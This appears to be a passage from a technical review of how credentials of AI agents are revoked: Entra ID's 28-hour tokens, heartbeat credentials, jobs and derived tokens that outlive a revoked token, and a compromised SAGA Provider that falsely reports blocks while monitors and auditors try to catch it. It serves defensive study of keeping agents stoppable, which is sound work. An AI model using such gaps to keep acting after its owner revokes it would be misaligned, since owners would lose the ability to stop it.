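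Collecting messages from the issuer instead of having them pushed doesn't automatically fix the fault. In another test, the issuer had already marked a pushed message as delivered, so it was no longer queued for collection.

### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Fast revocation can justify a longer token lifetime, because a stolen token can be cut off before it expires. Microsoft applies this reasoning in continuous access evaluation, a feature of its login service, Entra ID. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that Entra ID normally applies a company's access rules only when it issues a token, and that services then check the token locally. Under continuous access evaluation, services such as Exchange Online and Teams also subscribe to messages from Entra ID.

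At launch, these messages covered deleted or disabled accounts, password changes, newly enabled multifactor authentication, high-risk users and administrators revoking a user's refresh tokens. Microsoft aimed for instant enforcement but warned that a message could take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

Microsoft issues tokens that last up to 28 hours in sessions that support this system, compared with a default of one hour elsewhere. An agent that works for 24 hours would need 23 renewals with one-hour tokens but none with a 28-hour token, so a short outage at Entra ID would be less likely to interrupt it.

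Whether the longer lifetime is safer depends on whether the thief can renew the token and how soon somebody notices the theft. If a thief copies a new one-hour token and can't renew it, it stops working within an hour, even if nobody notices. A 28-hour token may keep working for 15 minutes after it is revoked, so it is sure to be safer only if somebody notices the theft and revokes the token within 45 minutes. Railway took six and a half hours to notice its intruder. With a delay like that, a thief could use a 28-hour token for at least as long. If nobody noticed, the thief could use it for all 28 hours.

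If the thief can renew the token, an administrator can revoke the refresh tokens, but an ordinary access token may still work for up to another hour. Continuous access evaluation reduces this to 15 minutes at most. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends also limiting the number of times a token can be used, in case a revocation arrives late.

Microsoft's system can also block some stolen tokens when nobody has noticed the theft. According to Microsoft, Entra ID sends a company's permitted address ranges to supported services, which reject a token presented from anywhere else. This suits agents that run on a company's own servers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has hijacked one of them. In *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), Office 365 for IT Pros questions whether 28-hour tokens are wise when not every application supports the system.

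### Heartbeat credentials

In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026), Deochake proposes a form of revocation that doesn't require a message to reach the service. A coordinating agent starts other agents, called workers. Every ten seconds, the coordinator signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current ten-second period. A worker must attach a recent heartbeat each time it proves its identity. The service verifies the heartbeat with a stored public key and rejects it if it is too old.

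When the owner stops the coordinator, the heartbeats stop too, and every worker soon loses access. If the service accepts heartbeats up to W seconds old, the coordinator sends one every H seconds and the clocks differ by at most ε seconds, the workers lose access within

W + H + ε

seconds. With W = 30, H = 10 and accurate clocks, this is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds in a test.

Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, because a one-hour token can last 3,600 seconds. But the comparison assumes the service never checks the token with the issuer. While the network is working, a service that checks at each use would stop the workers sooner than heartbeats do. The advantage of heartbeats is that they keep the limit at 40 seconds during an outage, when revocation messages and new status lists can't arrive.

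In a test with five workers running GPT-4o-mini, Deochake stopped the coordinator and counted the workers' later calls. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds before the test ended. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 in an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The heartbeats didn't slow the workers, so a quota would still have helped during those 11.9 seconds.

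The main drawback is that a lost heartbeat looks the same as a revocation. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 1.11% of honest attempts when they accepted heartbeats up to ten seconds old, and 0.15% when the limit was 30 seconds. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the error rate at the 30-second limit to 0.01%.

Heartbeats also don't detect theft. A thief who copied a worker's key and a fresh heartbeat could sign in alongside the real worker until Deochake stopped the coordinator. The thief lost access 13.2 seconds later. A thief who steals the coordinator's own signing key can produce new heartbeats, and somebody then has to tell every service to stop trusting that key.

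### What outlives a revoked token

Before the owner revokes an agent's token, the agent may have used it to create other tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revoking those tokens a largely unsolved problem when agents can pass on narrower tokens offline, because no clear mechanism carries the revocation down the chain. In Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example, the user can revoke the coordinating agent's token as an emergency stop. A booking service will then refuse the flight agent's booking, but only if it looks up the whole chain behind the flight agent's token and finds the revoked one.

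An agent that was offline during the revocation may come back with an old token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose checking an agent's whole ancestry each time it tries to do something important. If any ancestor has lost its authority, the agent needs a new and independent grant before it can continue.

Revoking a token may not stop jobs that a service has already accepted, because the service may not check the token again before finishing them. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), Zhu and Wang describe an agent that reserves something with a provider and puts a job in a queue. Its owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's program exit, but a remote worker can still take the job from the queue and complete the purchase. The table summarises what each sign of success does not rule out.

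| What the owner sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The receiving agent confirms the cancellation | The underlying work continues, because cancellation is often only a request |
| The agent's program exits | Jobs in other companies' queues run |
| The issuer revokes the token | Derived tokens and accepted jobs still take effect |
| One service reports that it has no jobs left | A job arrives from another service |

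In the proposed solution, the issuer first stops anyone from creating new tokens or jobs under the old authority. Each service then checks each job again at the moment it would take effect, and refuses it if it depends on that authority. The services also account for every job in transit between them. The owner is told either that the old authority can no longer have any effect, that it still can, or that its status is unknown. A timeout is never treated as confirmation that the revocation succeeded.

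In Zhu and Wang's tests, a job scheduled before the shutdown still took effect in both runs that relied on cancellation and in one run where only the issuer acted. The services blocked it in both runs that added the final check, and also when an old program tried again after the shutdown. These few constructed cases illustrate the problem well but give little evidence of how common it is. The method can't give a positive answer if a service provides no reliable information about its jobs.

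A delay before important actions gives a revocation time to take effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, where a record becomes final only after a number of blocks. The trade has to wait 64 blocks, and a revocation takes about 20 to become final. If Alice revokes the agent's permission five blocks after it submits the trade, the revocation is final at block 25 and the trade fails. If she waits until block 50, the revocation isn't final until block 70, too late to stop the trade. She therefore has about 44 blocks to notice the problem and revoke the permission.

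Revoking the token cannot recover data the thief has already copied. If the data contains other credentials, as Cloudflare's support cases did, the owner has to replace those separately.

### Blocking the wrong agent

Cancelling everything connected to a stolen token can stop legitimate work. In Zhu and Wang's example, a worker serves two customers. If one customer's authority ends, the worker should lose the jobs that depend on that authority but keep the other customer's jobs. *VERA* (2026) similarly requires that, in chains of agents, a revocation specify the grant that has ended and an agent with another valid grant stay active.

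To do this, the system has to remember who granted each permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before the company revokes its manager's permission. If the agent's only permission came from the manager, the export should stop. If the company also gave the agent permission directly, the export should go ahead. Before the revocation, a list of who may do what is identical in both cases.

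Language models shouldn't decide the effect of a revocation from a summary of events. Choi and colleagues gave four models 16 pairs of cases in which the same revocation should have opposite results. With a short extract of the history, the models got both answers right in at most two pairs. When a trusted system supplied the correct decision for each case, they got 15 or 16 pairs right.

When only some agents are suspect, a system can restrict the part of a task that depends on them. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes this for a chain in which one agent is compromised but the agents below it still have valid tokens. The design can also let an affected agent continue with fewer permissions. It refuses requests by default if security information is missing or out of date, so a broken monitoring system could stop uncompromised agents. Khan and Syed work through examples but have not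 tested the design in operation.

Attackers could exploit automatic blocking. Suppose a thief presents a copied SAGA token to Alice's agent without having the keys of Bob's agent. Alice's agent refuses the token, but if it also blocked Bob's agent, the thief could use the token to cut Bob's agent off from Alice's. It would be better to cancel the token, block the agent that presented it and warn Bob.

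Owners also need a way to undo a block. Surapani and colleagues recommend separate states for suspended and retired agents, so that an owner can pause an agent during an investigation and keep its records. In SAGA, Alice can reverse a block by restoring the old rule. If her agent has deleted Bob's tokens, his agent must use another one-time key to replace each token, so Alice may need to increase his agent's allowance.

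### When the Provider itself is compromised

Blocking an agent through SAGA's Provider works only if the Provider follows the protocol. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks in which the attacker controlled part of the Provider. In one, the Provider's control software discarded an owner's request to revoke or change an agent but reported success. In another, the database applied a new contact policy to the wrong agent and also reported success. Either attack could leave Alice believing she had blocked Bob's agent while it continued to get keys.

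Other attacks gave away extra keys. The control software handed a hostile agent all of the target's available one-time keys instead of one, and the database copied an agent's keys to the attacker when its owner registered it. The Provider can't make up new keys that work, because Alice's agent needs the matching private halves, so it can give away at most her current supply. A blocklist in Alice's own agent would still stop Bob's agent, whatever the Provider did, but it wouldn't stop another agent using the leaked keys.

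Laws and colleagues propose three defences. The first is auditing, in which users create test agents and check how the Provider treats them. For example, an auditor registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to contact it. If the contact succeeds, the Provider has failed the test.

Suppose an auditor makes m checks in each cycle, a cycle takes time δ, and the Provider misbehaves on any given request with probability α. If a check detects misbehaviour with probability q, the chance that at least one check in a cycle does so is 1 − (1 − αq)^m. The expected time until detection is therefore

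δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

With four checks every 15 seconds and q = 1, a Provider that misbehaves on 30% of requests lasts about 20 seconds on average. At 1%, the average rises to just over six minutes, and at 0.01% to more than ten hours.

The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. Laws and colleagues recommend making auditors look like ordinary users so that the Provider can't behave well only for them. But an attacker interested only in Alice doesn't need to recognise auditors. The Provider could ignore her request to block Bob's agent and answer everybody else correctly, and no test with other agents would reveal this. If Bob has regained control of his agent, he could check by asking for a key, which the Provider should refuse.

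Monitoring is better at catching attacks on one person. The cloud operator records the requests that reach the Provider and compares them with changes in its database. If the Provider confirms Alice's block but the database doesn't change, or the wrong agent's policy changes, the records don't match. In the tests, the monitor waited 100 milliseconds for a matching change before raising an alarm, and it detected every attack that the researchers introduced. But monitoring requires an honest operator and trustworthy records, and it can't undo requests that an attacker made before the alarm.

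The strongest defence is full replication, in which several machines must agree on each change. With four machines, the system still works if an attacker controls one, so a single compromised machine can't falsely confirm a block. It could still leak the one-time keys it stores, however.

| Defence | False confirmation of a block | Speed compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | Prevents it if attackers control no more than one machine in four | About 1% |
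| Monitoring | Detects it after a short delay | About 95% |
| Auditing | May detect it if the Provider also misleads auditors | About 85% |

Laws and colleagues measured these speeds for requests to contact another agent, with only the database replicated. Replicating the control software too would probably slow the system further. In the auditing test, the auditors' requests made up a quarter of the load, so less frequent audits should add less load but take longer to find a problem.

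An operator could reserve full replication for the most sensitive agents. Laws and colleagues estimated that a system with one fully replicated part and nine monitored parts would have an average delay of 0.63 seconds per task, compared with 0.33 seconds for monitoring alone. Agents in the replicated part would still wait about two and a half seconds.
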